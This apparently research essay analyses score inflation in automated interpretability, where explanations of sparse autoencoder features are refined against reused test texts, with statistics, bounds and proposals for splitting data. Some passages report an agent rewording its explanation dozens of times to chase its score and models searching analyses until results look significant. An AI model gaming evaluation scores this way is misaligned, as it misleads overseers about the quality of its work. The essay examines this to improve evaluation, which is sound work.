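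A shift that affects everything equally is like the term $c$ above. It makes scores from different draws hard to compare, but it doesn't help a loop pick a lucky explanation when the loop scores all its candidates on the same texts. Removing the shift would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, judging from the published averages and spreads.

The simulation test was also unusually small. With its prompt, the simulator gives one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as a token-level score. Correlations between ten pairs of unrelated numbers have an SD of 0.33, so the SD of 0.21 to 0.35 among scores within a draw isn't surprising. A simulation score computed over thousands of tokens should be more stable.

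A second experiment in the same paper more closely resembles a refinement loop. Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each explanation three times, and scored all four versions on the same texts. The ICC was much higher, at 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation and 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. But these figures are high partly because features differ so much. A loop compares explanations of one feature, so the relevant quantity is the spread among the paraphrases, which is roughly the overall SD times $\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}$.

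| Score | ICC across paraphrases (Pythia, Apertus) | Approximate SD among paraphrases | 2.16 times that SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Detection | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.085 | 0.18 |

The last column estimates how far the best of 40 paraphrases would beat the average paraphrase. Not all of that gap would be score inflation, because some wordings may be easier for the scorer to apply and would keep their advantage on new texts. The test sets were also small, with ten activating and ten non-activating texts for detection. Noise from the choice of texts shrinks with the square root of their number, so using 25 times as many would reduce it to a fifth.

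NeuronScope used different models and texts, so we can't tell from these numbers how much noise it had. But an SD between a fifth and two-fifths of the simulation figure would be enough to produce its entire gain, so it would be unwise to assume the noise was negligible.

### Two halves of the same test

Chen directly tested the choice between explanations, using 105 explanations of 49 features from Neuronpedia. Most features had only two candidate explanations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored every explanation on the short excerpts stored on Neuronpedia and on a new set of longer excerpts, normally ten per feature.

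The same explanation scored highest on both sets for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about 23 expected by chance. To test whether small samples could explain the other 13, Chen repeatedly split each set in half and compared the top-scoring explanations. These differed between halves of the same set 25% of the time for one set and 31% for the other, and between halves of different sets 29% of the time. The differences between the sets are therefore about what small samples would produce, and Chen concludes that ten excerpts per feature are too few to tell whether changing the texts changes how the explanations rank.

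The disagreement within a set is the more interesting result for score inflation. If the gaps between candidates' scores are roughly normal, a disagreement rate of $p$ implies a correlation of about $\cos(\pi p)$ between the gaps on the two halves, or 0.71 and 0.56 here. A full set has twice as many texts, which raises the reliability to about 0.83 and 0.72. By the formula above, noise would then account for roughly 17% to 28% of the gain from picking the better explanation.

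This rough estimate suggests that selection mostly finds real differences in this case. But the candidates were fairly different from one another, and included explanations by both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4o mini. Late in a refinement loop, the candidates are often rewordings of one good explanation. The real differences between them are smaller, so a larger share of any further gain is likely to be luck.

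### Combining many small pieces of luck

A refinement loop can inflate scores more than best-of-N selection, which benefits only from the luck of a single candidate. The loop can use earlier scores to combine many details that scored well by chance into one explanation.

Suppose a feature is active in half of 1,000 texts, and 500 rules each answer yes or no at random for every text. Each rule's true accuracy is 50%, but its measured accuracy on these texts varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 500 rules should score about 3.04 standard deviations above the average, which is an accuracy of about 55%.

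Now use the scores differently. Take every rule that did worse than 50% and reverse its answers. Each rule now agrees with the data slightly more often than not, with an average accuracy of 51.3%. Then combine all 500 rules by majority vote. For a given text, the expected number of correct votes is about 256.3, only 6.3 more than half. But the SD of the number of correct votes is 11.2, so the expected lead is 0.56 SDs, and the majority will be right about 71% of the time. In general, for $k$ rules and $n$ texts, the accuracy of the vote is approximately

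$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. On new texts, its accuracy would be 50%, since it contains no information about the feature at all.

| Random rules tried on 1,000 texts | Best single rule | Majority vote after reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 500 | 55% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 96% |

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that works the same way but uses averages instead of votes. An analyst has $n$ samples of $d$ unrelated measurements, each with a true average of zero. The analyst flips the sign of every measurement whose sample average is negative, then adds them all up. After scaling, the total appears to have an average of $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, the same expression as inside the formula above, although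 its true average is zero.

In both examples, only the last step depends on earlier results. The analyst could have written all 500 rules in advance and needs only one bit of feedback about each. A single step of adaptive reuse is enough to turn 500 negligible chance effects into a large error.

An explanation can also accumulate chance gains in score through "or" clauses and exceptions. Suppose the "stop" feature is active in one text about waiting at a red light, for reasons unrelated to traffic. An interpreter might extend its explanation to "'stop' after a negated verb, or waiting at traffic lights". The score on the selection set goes up, so the clause stays. A few rounds later, the interpreter might also exclude recipes, because a negated "stop" in one recipe happened not to activate the feature.

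Suppose that each proposed clause is useless on new texts but changes the selection-set score by a random amount with an SD of 0.01. The loop keeps a clause only if it raises the score, so the average gain per proposal is 0.004. If the clauses affect different texts, so that their gains add, 20 proposals would raise the score by 0.08. Choosing only the best of the 20 clauses would raise it by 0.019.

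Real loops should inflate scores less than this. A competent interpreter proposes clauses because they seem to fit the feature, and many of them will be right. An explanation limited to a sentence or two also can't hold hundreds of exceptions. Still, a refined explanation that has accumulated unrelated conditions deserves more suspicion than a short one with the same score.

### How many texts are enough

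Keeping apparent accuracy close to true accuracy takes far more data for the majority vote than for the best single rule. For the best single rule, keeping the two within one percentage point of each other, on average, would require about 23,000 texts for 500 rules and 34,000 for 5,000 rules. The same target for the majority vote would require about 500,000 texts for 500 rules and 5 million for 5,000.

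Dwork and colleagues state that someone who fixes $m$ questions in advance, each about the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, can answer all of them to within $\tau$ using a number of samples proportional to $\log m/\tau^2$. If the questions can depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the same data, the number needed can grow in proportion to $m$. In this worst case, the analyst uses the early answers to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset and then asks a question designed to fit it. Methods that restrict the answers or add noise to them, such as Thresholdout, can support far more questions.

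The possible inflation depends on how the candidate explanations are written as well as how many there are. Forty explanations written in advance carry much less risk of inflation than 40 that are each written using the scores of the one before.

### Limits on inflation

The majority vote can depend much more strongly on the selection set than the best single rule can. Choosing one of 500 rules has 500 possible outcomes and takes about 9 bits to record, while deciding whether to reverse each rule has $2^{500}$ possible outcomes and takes 500 bits.

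Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) formalize this idea as a description-length bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose that a search has at most $2^k$ possible results, and that each result, if chosen in advance, would have a probability of at most $\beta$ of getting a misleading score. Then the result the search picks has a probability of at most $2^k\beta$ of getting a misleading score. This follows from adding up the probabilities of a misleading score across all possible results.

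For an accuracy averaged over $n$ independent texts, the probability that a fixed explanation scores at least $\tau$ above its true accuracy is no more than $e^{-2n\tau^2}$. Multiplying this by $2^k$, setting the result to 5% and solving for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With at least 95% probability, the inflation is below this limit. Here is what it comes to for a selection set of 1,000 texts.

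| What the search is allowed to do | Bits | Limit on inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among 40 explanations written in advance | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| Revise 40 times, learning only whether each attempt beats the best so far | 40 | 0.12 |
| Search in any way, but return 15 words from a fixed list of 1,024 | 150 | 0.23 |
| Revise 40 times, learning each score to two decimal places | 266 | 0.31 |

Reducing the feedback to one bit per round lowers the limit from 0.31 to 0.12, but it also gives the interpreter less to learn from. Both limits hold only if the interpreter learns about the selection texts solely through the feedback. Keeping the explanation short gives some protection against score inflation even if the interpreter reads those texts, and however many rounds the search takes.

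These are upper limits, and actual inflation will usually be lower. For the 500 reversed rules, the limit is 0.42, while the majority vote's inflation is about 0.21. When the selection set is small, the limits are too high to be useful. With 20 texts, the limit is 0.41 even for choosing among 40 prepared explanations. The formula applies to averages such as plain accuracy, so a simulation score, which is a correlation, would need a separate calculation.

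Counting the possible results ignores how likely each one is. If one explanation is so much better than its rivals that it wins on almost any set of texts, its victory depends very little on the luck of this particular set. Mutual information, $I$, measures how strongly the choice of winner depends on the candidates' scores on this set. Daniel Russo and James Zou proved that, for normal noise with SD $\sigma$, the expected inflation is at most

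$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

with $I$ in units based on natural logarithms. For 40 equally good explanations with independent noise, $I$ is $\ln 40$ and the bound is 2.72 SDs, not far above the exact value of 2.16. If one explanation wins 95% of the time and the other 39 share the remaining 5%, $I$ is at most 0.38 and the bound falls to 0.87 SDs.

This bound limits only the average inflation. Dwork and colleagues point out that a search with low mutual information can still have a high chance of a large error. Suppose an explanation chosen in advance would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading score. If the search has only two possible results (one bit of description length), that probability can at most double. Their formula allows it to rise to 2.5% if we know only that the mutual information is one bit. A mutual-information bound is therefore better suited to claims about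 average inflation over many features, while a guarantee for one particular explanation needs something stricter, such as a limit on the number of possible results.

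## What happens when interpreters and other searchers chase a score

The limits above allow a lot of inflation, but a real interpreter may never search well enough to reach them. Parkhamchuk and Payne have looked most closely at what an interpreter does with its scores. In autumn 2025, as part of SPAR, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors, they built an agent that could score its own draft explanations while it investigated a feature.

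### An agent that could check its own score

The project began with the failures of Delphi, EleutherAI's library for writing and scoring explanations in a single pass. Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's explanations of 50 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described a feature's inputs when the feature is easier to understand by its effect on the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong.

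They gave the agent tools for these problems. It could look at examples from the whole range of activations, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the feature and observe the model's output, save notes, and call a scorer. They then compared the agent on 27 features with Delphi and with interpretability researchers who investigated the features by hand on Neuronpedia.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
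|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The embedding score uses a small model that turns text into vectors. It measures how reliably the activating texts lie closer to the explanation than the non-activating ones do.)

The study's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% and 84% for the automated methods. This overstates the gap, because 58% is the humans' detection score, while the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The 2.2-point difference between the agent and Delphi on 27 features could be chance. So the agent's investigation, costing $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, brought no measurable improvement over a single pass.

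In one run, on feature 7, the agent tested four theories in five rounds of experiments. It then stopped investigating and reworded its explanation 45 times in a row, trying to raise its score by 2%. On a detection test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, the size that Paulo and colleagues used, two percentage points is four answers. By the best-of-N formula, picking the best of 45 equally good wordings would produce a gain of that size if the luck specific to each wording had an SD of only 0.9 points. Scores varied several times as much across the paraphrases that van der Ben and colleagues tested, though their tests were much smaller. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report whether the agent succeeded, but such a small gain after so many attempts would be very weak evidence of a better explanation.

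In several runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it and finished with a worse one. It may have been chasing the score. It may also have forgotten earlier findings, since long runs took 60,000 to 350,000 tokens and it tended to favour the most recent ones. Having the agent recall its saved notes before the final draft consistently improved the result, which suggests that forgetting was at least part of the problem.

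Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result. It beat both Delphi and the agent. They concluded that everything they tried drifted towards "gaming the scoring method rather than producing better explanations".

### Luck, scorer habits and weak features

"Gaming" could mean two different things here, and only one of them would disappear on new texts.

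The amount of score inflation depends on whether the agent's scoring tool used the same texts as the final comparison, which the published overview doesn't specify. According to EleutherAI's documentation, Delphi uses separate sets of a feature's texts for writing and scoring explanations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne connected their agent to Delphi's scoring code. If they kept this split, the agent may well have received scores on the same texts used to calculate its final score of 81.6%. It would then probably score lower on new texts and trail Delphi by more, since Delphi writes each explanation once without seeing a score.

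The script's win calls for the same caution. On a fixed set of texts, the highest of several scores can't be lower than any one of them, whether or not the strategies differ in quality. The 27 features show roughly how much this can matter. Judging from the paper's averages for groups of features, taking the highest-scoring of the three explanations for each feature yields about 85.5%, which beats Delphi by 1.7 points without anyone writing a new explanation. Only part of that gain would survive on new texts, and how much depends on how noisy the scores were. The script's lead is even harder to interpret because the paper gives no figures for it.

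Inflation can't explain the humans' low scores, though. Delphi doesn't select among explanations by score, and it still scores 16 points higher than the humans. For feature 1, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and got 97.5% for detection. A human expert wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and to "to" in "to date", and got 59%. The longer explanation covers every text that the shorter one covers. A careful reader using it could lose points only on non-activating texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", which are unlikely to make up much of the test, so most of the drop must come from the way the scorer applied the explanation. On feature 7, a human explanation that held up in manual testing scored 30.5% for detection, when guessing would give about 50%.

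A loop that maximises such a score will tend to drop qualifications, which is a form of scorer exploitation. This fits what Parkhamchuk and Payne found when they revised their agent's instructions, which was itself a refinement loop run by people. The agent's explanations came to resemble Delphi's, which they attribute to the scorer rewarding that style. The agent also rarely used its steering tool, although they estimate that about 15% of features are best described by their effect on the output. Descriptions of output effects don't help with detection or fuzzing. For feature 11, the explanation from the expert who identified the effect scored 55% for detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

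The scorers still have some value. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 texts, and found rank correlations with those ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. The embedding score, on which the human experts nearly matched the agent, reached only 0.32. Parkhamchuk and Payne themselves chose the five criteria by which they call the experts' explanations better, and the experts were writing to satisfy those criteria.

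They also suggest that the scores have a ceiling, but they call their evidence for it weak, and that seems right. Many SAE features may have no clean one-sentence description, in which case no method could score much higher. Scores do fall as features become more diffuse. When a single token accounts for at least half of a feature's total activation, the best of the three explanations averages 91.6%. When the most common token accounts for less than a tenth, it averages 76.7%. But each group has only five features, and the same pattern would appear if the scorer were worse at applying diffuse descriptions. The experts' results don't establish a ceiling either, because the experts weren't writing for the scorer. The script scored higher than both automated methods, so either those methods hadn't reached a ceiling or the script's higher score was due to chance.

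### Ten analyses of one experiment

The effect of luck is easier to isolate when the right answer is known. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, had language models analyse randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive.

The data described real racing drivers, advertisements, products and beer reviewers, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to a fictional treatment or a control group. In each of ten rounds, a model chose which facts about their past to adjust for. Such adjustments can make an estimate more precise, and they don't bias it if the analyst chooses them without seeing the results. But the model saw the estimated effect, confidence interval and p-value after every attempt, and at the end chose which analysis to report. The prompt also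 mentioned that a product team believed the treatment worked.

Eleven models analysed 240 experiments each and reported a significant effect in 11.1% of cases, where a valid test should give 5%. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, already gave 7.5%. The search therefore accounts for 3.6 of the 6.1 percentage points above 5%.

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, but the increase from 7.5% to 11.1% is only about what one and a half independent attempts would produce. The increase is small because ten analyses of the same outcomes mostly agree with one another, just as 40 rewordings of one explanation mostly succeed and fail on the same texts.

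He and colleagues propose a remedy called Lock Before Reveal, which divides the experiment into ten batches. The model must commit to an analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes, but can then use those outcomes to choose the analysis of the next batch. The final estimate combines all ten. False positives fell to 6.8%, about the same rate as with no search. To check that committing before seeing the outcomes was responsible, the researchers took the analyses that the models had proposed under this rule, ran each one on the complete data and reported the most significant result. The false positive rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

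The starting rate of 7.5% may have been bad luck in the random assignments. In a separate check with 2,000 new assignments and a real effect, the intervals from Lock Before Reveal missed the true effect about 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals from the most misleading of ten analyses missed it about 8% of the time.

A refinement loop could also score each draft on a new batch of texts, but it couldn't combine the batches in the same way. Every batch in the experiment estimates the same treatment effect, whichever analysis the model uses, while each batch in the loop would score a different explanation. The combined score would therefore be an average across drafts rather than a score for the one the loop returns.

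### Why heavily reused test sets held up

Machine learning competitions have provided a much larger version of this experiment for years, with reassuring results. During a prediction competition, the website Kaggle publishes each submission's score on one part of the test set (the public score). It withholds the score on the other part (the private score) until the end, when the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

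If contestants had been fitting the public examples, public scores would have been systematically higher than private ones. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within about two percentage points, in either direction about equally often. Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In one of the four largest competitions, public scores for this group were about one point too high. In another, contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 examples, and the top group's private scores were if anything higher than its public ones. If that many submissions were independent and all had a true accuracy of 90%, the best public score would be about two points too high by luck. A finer statistical test did find more large gaps than chance predicts, especially among top submissions,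 so there was probably some overfitting, but it was small.

The ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the ranking of the models barely changed on new photographs. The Kaggle evidence is easier to interpret because most competitions split a single test set at random, so both parts contain the same kind of data.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured score inflation directly by training 36,000 models. For each of 40 pairings of a model type with a benchmark, they drew 30 random training settings and picked the best one twice, once by validation score and once by test score. They repeated this 30 times. If the validation and test sets are the same size, both picks are equally good on average, so the average difference between their test scores is the inflation.

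| Benchmark | Examples available before splitting | Average gain from choosing on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.12 points |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.62 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.28 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.13 points |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 2,767 | 1.80 points |

In 35 of the 40 pairings, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model had the same advantage, only two neighbouring pairs in the rankings changed places, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. But when a model with a test-tuned score competed against models with validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. This unfair comparison is the relevant one for refinement, because papers often compare unrefined explanations with refined ones scored on the data used to select them.

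*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also reports a reassuring result, with no overtuning in about 60% of searches. A search overtunes when it ends on a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already found. Similarly, the SPAR agent sometimes reached a correct explanation but ended with a worse one.

In theory, the worst-case overfitting was far greater. Kaggle's largest accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public examples. In a yes-or-no competition of that size, contestants could have combined random guesses in the same way as the 500 random rules and reached a public accuracy of about 62% with a true accuracy of 50%.

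Nobody seems to have done anything like this, and contestants had little reason to. They had training data to learn from, so a submission with a better public score was usually a better model. Their submissions also tended to make the same mistakes, since many used the same software libraries, and chance affects the scores of similar submissions in mostly the same way. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is devoted to this explanation. Theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* indicates that test sets with many possible answers are also harder to overfit, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Finally, contestants could test ideas on their own validation data. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) suggests that the public leaderboard then served as a second check, since a drop there would warn them that they were overfitting that data.

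### Two hundred texts instead of ten thousand

Some of these protections carry over to refinement loops. An interpreter usually proposes explanations because they fit the evidence, and its later drafts tend to resemble one another. But detection has only two possible answers, and the test sets are much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives 10,000 as the typical minimum in machine learning. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature, and van der Ben and colleagues used 20 for detection.

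Suppose a scorer using an explanation correctly classifies 80% of activating texts and 80% of non-activating ones. The table gives the noise in the explanation's balanced accuracy, and the expected inflation for the best of 40 equally good explanations when the noise in their scores is independent or has a correlation of 0.9.

| Texts, half of them activating | Noise SD | Inflation, independent luck | Inflation, correlation of 0.9 |
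|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 19 points | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

Inflation would hardly matter with 10,000 texts, even without the other protections, but with 20 it matters even when the explanations are near-copies of one another. Trying only 40 explanations in a loop, compared with the thousands of submissions in a Kaggle competition, doesn't help much. If candidates are equally good and their scores have independent random errors, going from 40 candidates to 35,000 only about doubles the inflation, while going from 10,000 texts to 200 multiplies it by seven.

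A few competitions in the Kaggle study had test sets of this size, and they are among the five with unusually large gaps. One had 90 public examples, and two others had 100 and 209 private ones. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as overfitting, since small samples produce large gaps even without it and the gaps shrank among the best submissions in some of these competitions. That is a fair reading, but the reassuring evidence then comes almost entirely from much larger tests.

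Fregonara and colleagues chose settings at random, without using earlier results, and call random search "a weak adaptive querier". They expect that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps. An interpreter that reads each score before writing its next draft is such a method, although the SPAR agent's 45 rewordings suggest it may not be a very efficient one.

Kaggle's remaining protection is the private part of the test set. The private examples decide the prize, so a contestant wins nothing by fitting the public ones. A refinement loop that reports its highest score has no such protection unless someone sets texts aside before the first round.

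## Dividing texts and features before refinement begins

Setting texts aside for a refinement loop takes more thought than splitting off a Kaggle test set at random, because texts come in related groups, most don't activate the feature, and developers may have tuned the interpreter on other features. But new data is usually much easier to get than it was for Kaggle or ImageNet.

### Splitting by document

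The safest procedure is to collect documents, remove near-duplicates, and randomly assign each whole document to the evidence, selection or final set before cutting the documents into excerpts and ranking the excerpts by activation.

Cutting documents into excerpts and shuffling them before the split can put parts of one article in both the selection set and the final set. Suppose the "stop" feature is active throughout an article about a bus strike, and the interpreter adds a clause about bus strikes. The clause raises the explanation's score on the selection set and again on final excerpts from the same article, so the inflation goes unnoticed. Splitting by document wouldn't prevent this if several newspapers reprinted the article. Researchers would have to remove the copies or keep each news source within one set.

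Prompts built from templates have the same problem, but worse. One experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* builds 32,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement from only ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words. A random split would have put every template in every set. The paper instead uses different templates and words for each stage, from calibration to final confirmation.

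The texts have to be split before they are ranked because the strongest examples are scarce. If the interpreter gets the 40 most activating texts in the corpus and the final set comes from the remainder, the final set contains none of the feature's strongest responses. The score could then fall even without inflation. The opposite mistake is to use the same top texts twice. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their test sequences as held-out, but they give the interpreter a feature's ten most activating excerpts and also use the ten most activating excerpts as the positive cases for detection. Unless they ranked two separate pools, these are the same texts.

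Data can also leak between splits in less obvious ways. *crossfit* (2026), which presents statistical software for splitting data, warns that such splits are easy to "get almost right", for instance by fitting a preprocessing step on the full dataset. The equivalent mistake here would be choosing which features to study by their scores on all the texts, or taking the worked examples in the interpreter's prompt from documents reserved for the final evaluation.

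### What the final set should represent

| Final texts | What a good score shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The most activating texts | The explanation covers the feature's strongest responses | Weaker responses, and texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature |
| Activating texts from the whole range, plus inactive ones | The explanation covers weak and strong responses | How often it would be wrong on ordinary text |
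| Random text | The predictions hold at natural frequencies | Rare features, which may not be active in the sample at all |
| Another corpus | The explanation carries over to a different kind of text | How much of any drop is inflation |

Studies with human raters often test explanations on top activations alone. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, or how many of the activating inputs the explanation covers. EleutherAI took five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range, which at least tests weaker responses.

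To measure score inflation, the final set should be built the same way as the selection set. Otherwise the drop in score reflects both inflation and the change of text. A second final set from another corpus is still useful if its score is reported separately. When van der Ben and colleagues explained and scored the same Pythia features on four corpora, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ICC across corpora was only 0.15. A stable average is therefore little evidence that any one explanation will carry over to another corpus.

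Most final sets contain a much higher share of activating texts than ordinary text does, because a random sample would contain almost none. This distorts some scores. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of texts, and the final set has 100 activating and 100 inactive texts. If the scorer labels 90 of the activating texts and 5 of the inactive ones as active, 95% of its "active" labels are correct. At the same rates, 10,000 ordinary texts would produce 90 correct "active" labels and 495 incorrect ones, so only 15% would be correct.

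Weighting corrects this without any new texts. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing text $x$ from ordinary text and $q(x)$ is the probability of drawing it for the final set, then for any quantity $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

Here each activating text gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each inactive text gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weights of the correct yes answers add up to 1.8 and those of the false alarms to 9.9, which gives 15% again.

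Oikarinen and colleagues use the same correction to estimate correlations for neurons in image models. They mostly show raters images that seem likely to matter to the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and a model's guess about whether the concept is present. This took about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for a similar error.

Weights can't make up for texts that had no chance of selection, so a final set made up of top activations tests an explanation only on top activations. Weights also don't remove noise. Five false alarms in 100 inactive texts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, which means that the share of yes answers that are correct on ordinary text could be anywhere from about 36% down to about 7%. Estimating that share well requires many more inactive texts. Balanced accuracy is less demanding because it scores activating and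 inactive texts separately before averaging, but it still depends on which texts are chosen within each group.

### Choosing texts that don't activate the feature

Random inactive texts are unlikely to reveal that an explanation such as "the word 'stop'" is too broad, even when the final set is carefully separated from the selection set. If one inactive text in 1,000 contains the word, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any text that contains it.

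Ma and colleagues therefore look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, these would include the sentences about the bus stop and the short stop in Leeds. They found that close negatives were more effective at proving explanations wrong, and that testing with them exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, describes the problem they target as a recall bias in detection scoring, where an explanation gains by covering the activating texts and loses very little by also covering too many others.

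*SAEExplainer* gives an example of a published explanation that was too broad. Neuronpedia described feature 1943 as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature. It responds to a much narrower subject, the programming language Dart. A detection test might have missed the problem, because random inactive texts would seldom be about web development.

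Close negatives can also come from a neighbouring feature. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, using features with similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are active together. McCann proposes choosing neighbours by how often they are active on the same texts as the target feature, then comparing a text on which only the target is active with one on which only the neighbour is. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann estimates that testing four pairs for each of eight neighbours would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. He hasn't yet tried the method with a language model as scorer.

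The score depends heavily on the mix of random and close negatives. Suppose a scorer given the explanation "the word 'stop'" accepts every activating text, rejects every random negative and accepts every close one. Its balanced accuracy is 1.0 with random negatives, 0.5 with close negatives and 0.75 with half of each. A loop that switches to close negatives partway through will therefore seem to get worse, and scores from two papers with different mixes aren't comparable. Reporting the error rates for random and close negatives separately avoids this problem.

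Close negatives also need splitting, so the final set should have its own, taken from different documents. Ma and colleagues pair their test with a method that refines explanations repeatedly, and any refinement loop that receives close negatives as feedback can learn exceptions for those particular sentences.

### How many texts to set aside

For an accuracy of 80%, a 95% margin of error of five percentage points requires

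$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

independent texts. The same total works for balanced accuracy if half of the texts are activating and the scorer is right on 80% of each half.

| Independent texts | 95% margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points |
| 20 | 18 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 246 | 5 points |
| 1,537 | 2 points |

The formula is only approximate for small samples. An exact calculation for eight correct answers out of ten gives an interval from 44% to 97%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. A ten-text score can show that an explanation isn't hopeless, but not whether refinement improved it by five points. Using fresh texts removes the inflation, but a score from only ten of them can still be far from the explanation's true accuracy.

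Comparing two explanations on the same texts is more efficient, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. If the first draft and the refined version disagree on 10% of texts, 246 texts are enough to estimate that difference to within about four points, and about 960 to within two.

These figures assume independent texts. Suppose that 250 excerpts come from 25 documents, ten from each, and that right and wrong answers within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The effective sample size is then $250/(1+9\times0.2) \approx 89$ independent texts, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 8.3. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* accounts for this correlation by resampling whole articles when computing an interval.

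### New texts or new features

New texts are enough to test one explanation of one feature, but testing whether an interpreter writes good explanations also requires features that weren't used to develop the interpreter.

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 50 features and keeps the best one, scoring every explanation on new texts. Each score is an uninflated measure of its own explanation, but the chosen prompt may suit those 50 features unusually well. If the prompts are equally good overall, and each prompt's score on each feature varies by chance with an SD of ten points, the winner's average will overestimate its performance on other features by about 2.6 points. Worked examples, saved strategies and learned skills can overfit in the same way, which is why DAFI tested its skills on 50 features that hadn't contributed to them.

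In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone, without seeing any texts that activate it. They test the model only on features that weren't used in training, including features from separately trained SAEs and from other language models. They measure the share of features for which the new explanation agrees with Neuronpedia's, and acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

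The agreement rate depended heavily on which features were held out. After training on 48,000 features, the largest version agreed with Neuronpedia on 56.1% of 1,000 held-out features sampled from the whole SAE, but on 80.5% of 200 held-out features with low index numbers, which the SAE's training method prioritises. Both groups had passed the same strict quality filter. A description of held-out features is therefore incomplete without the sampling method. Many feature browsers and tutorials start from the low-numbered features.

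Features can also be near-duplicates. Of the 722 human-labelled features that McCann analysed, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". A random split would put "plural nouns" features on both sides, which is fine for a claim about other features from the same collection, since those will include more plural nouns. For a claim about unfamiliar concepts, all features with the same label should go into the same set.

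For a claim about an interpreter, the sample size is the number of features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) made 14,400 requests to language models in one experiment but counts only 80 observations, one for each artificial feature, and resamples features to get its intervals. With 2,000 texts to score, it is usually better to test many features on a few texts each. If true accuracy varies between features with an SD of 12 points, testing ten features on 200 texts each gives a margin of error of about 7.6 points for the average. Testing 100 features on 20 texts each reduces the margin to 2.9 points. However, running the refinement loop on ten times as many features may cost more than the scoring.

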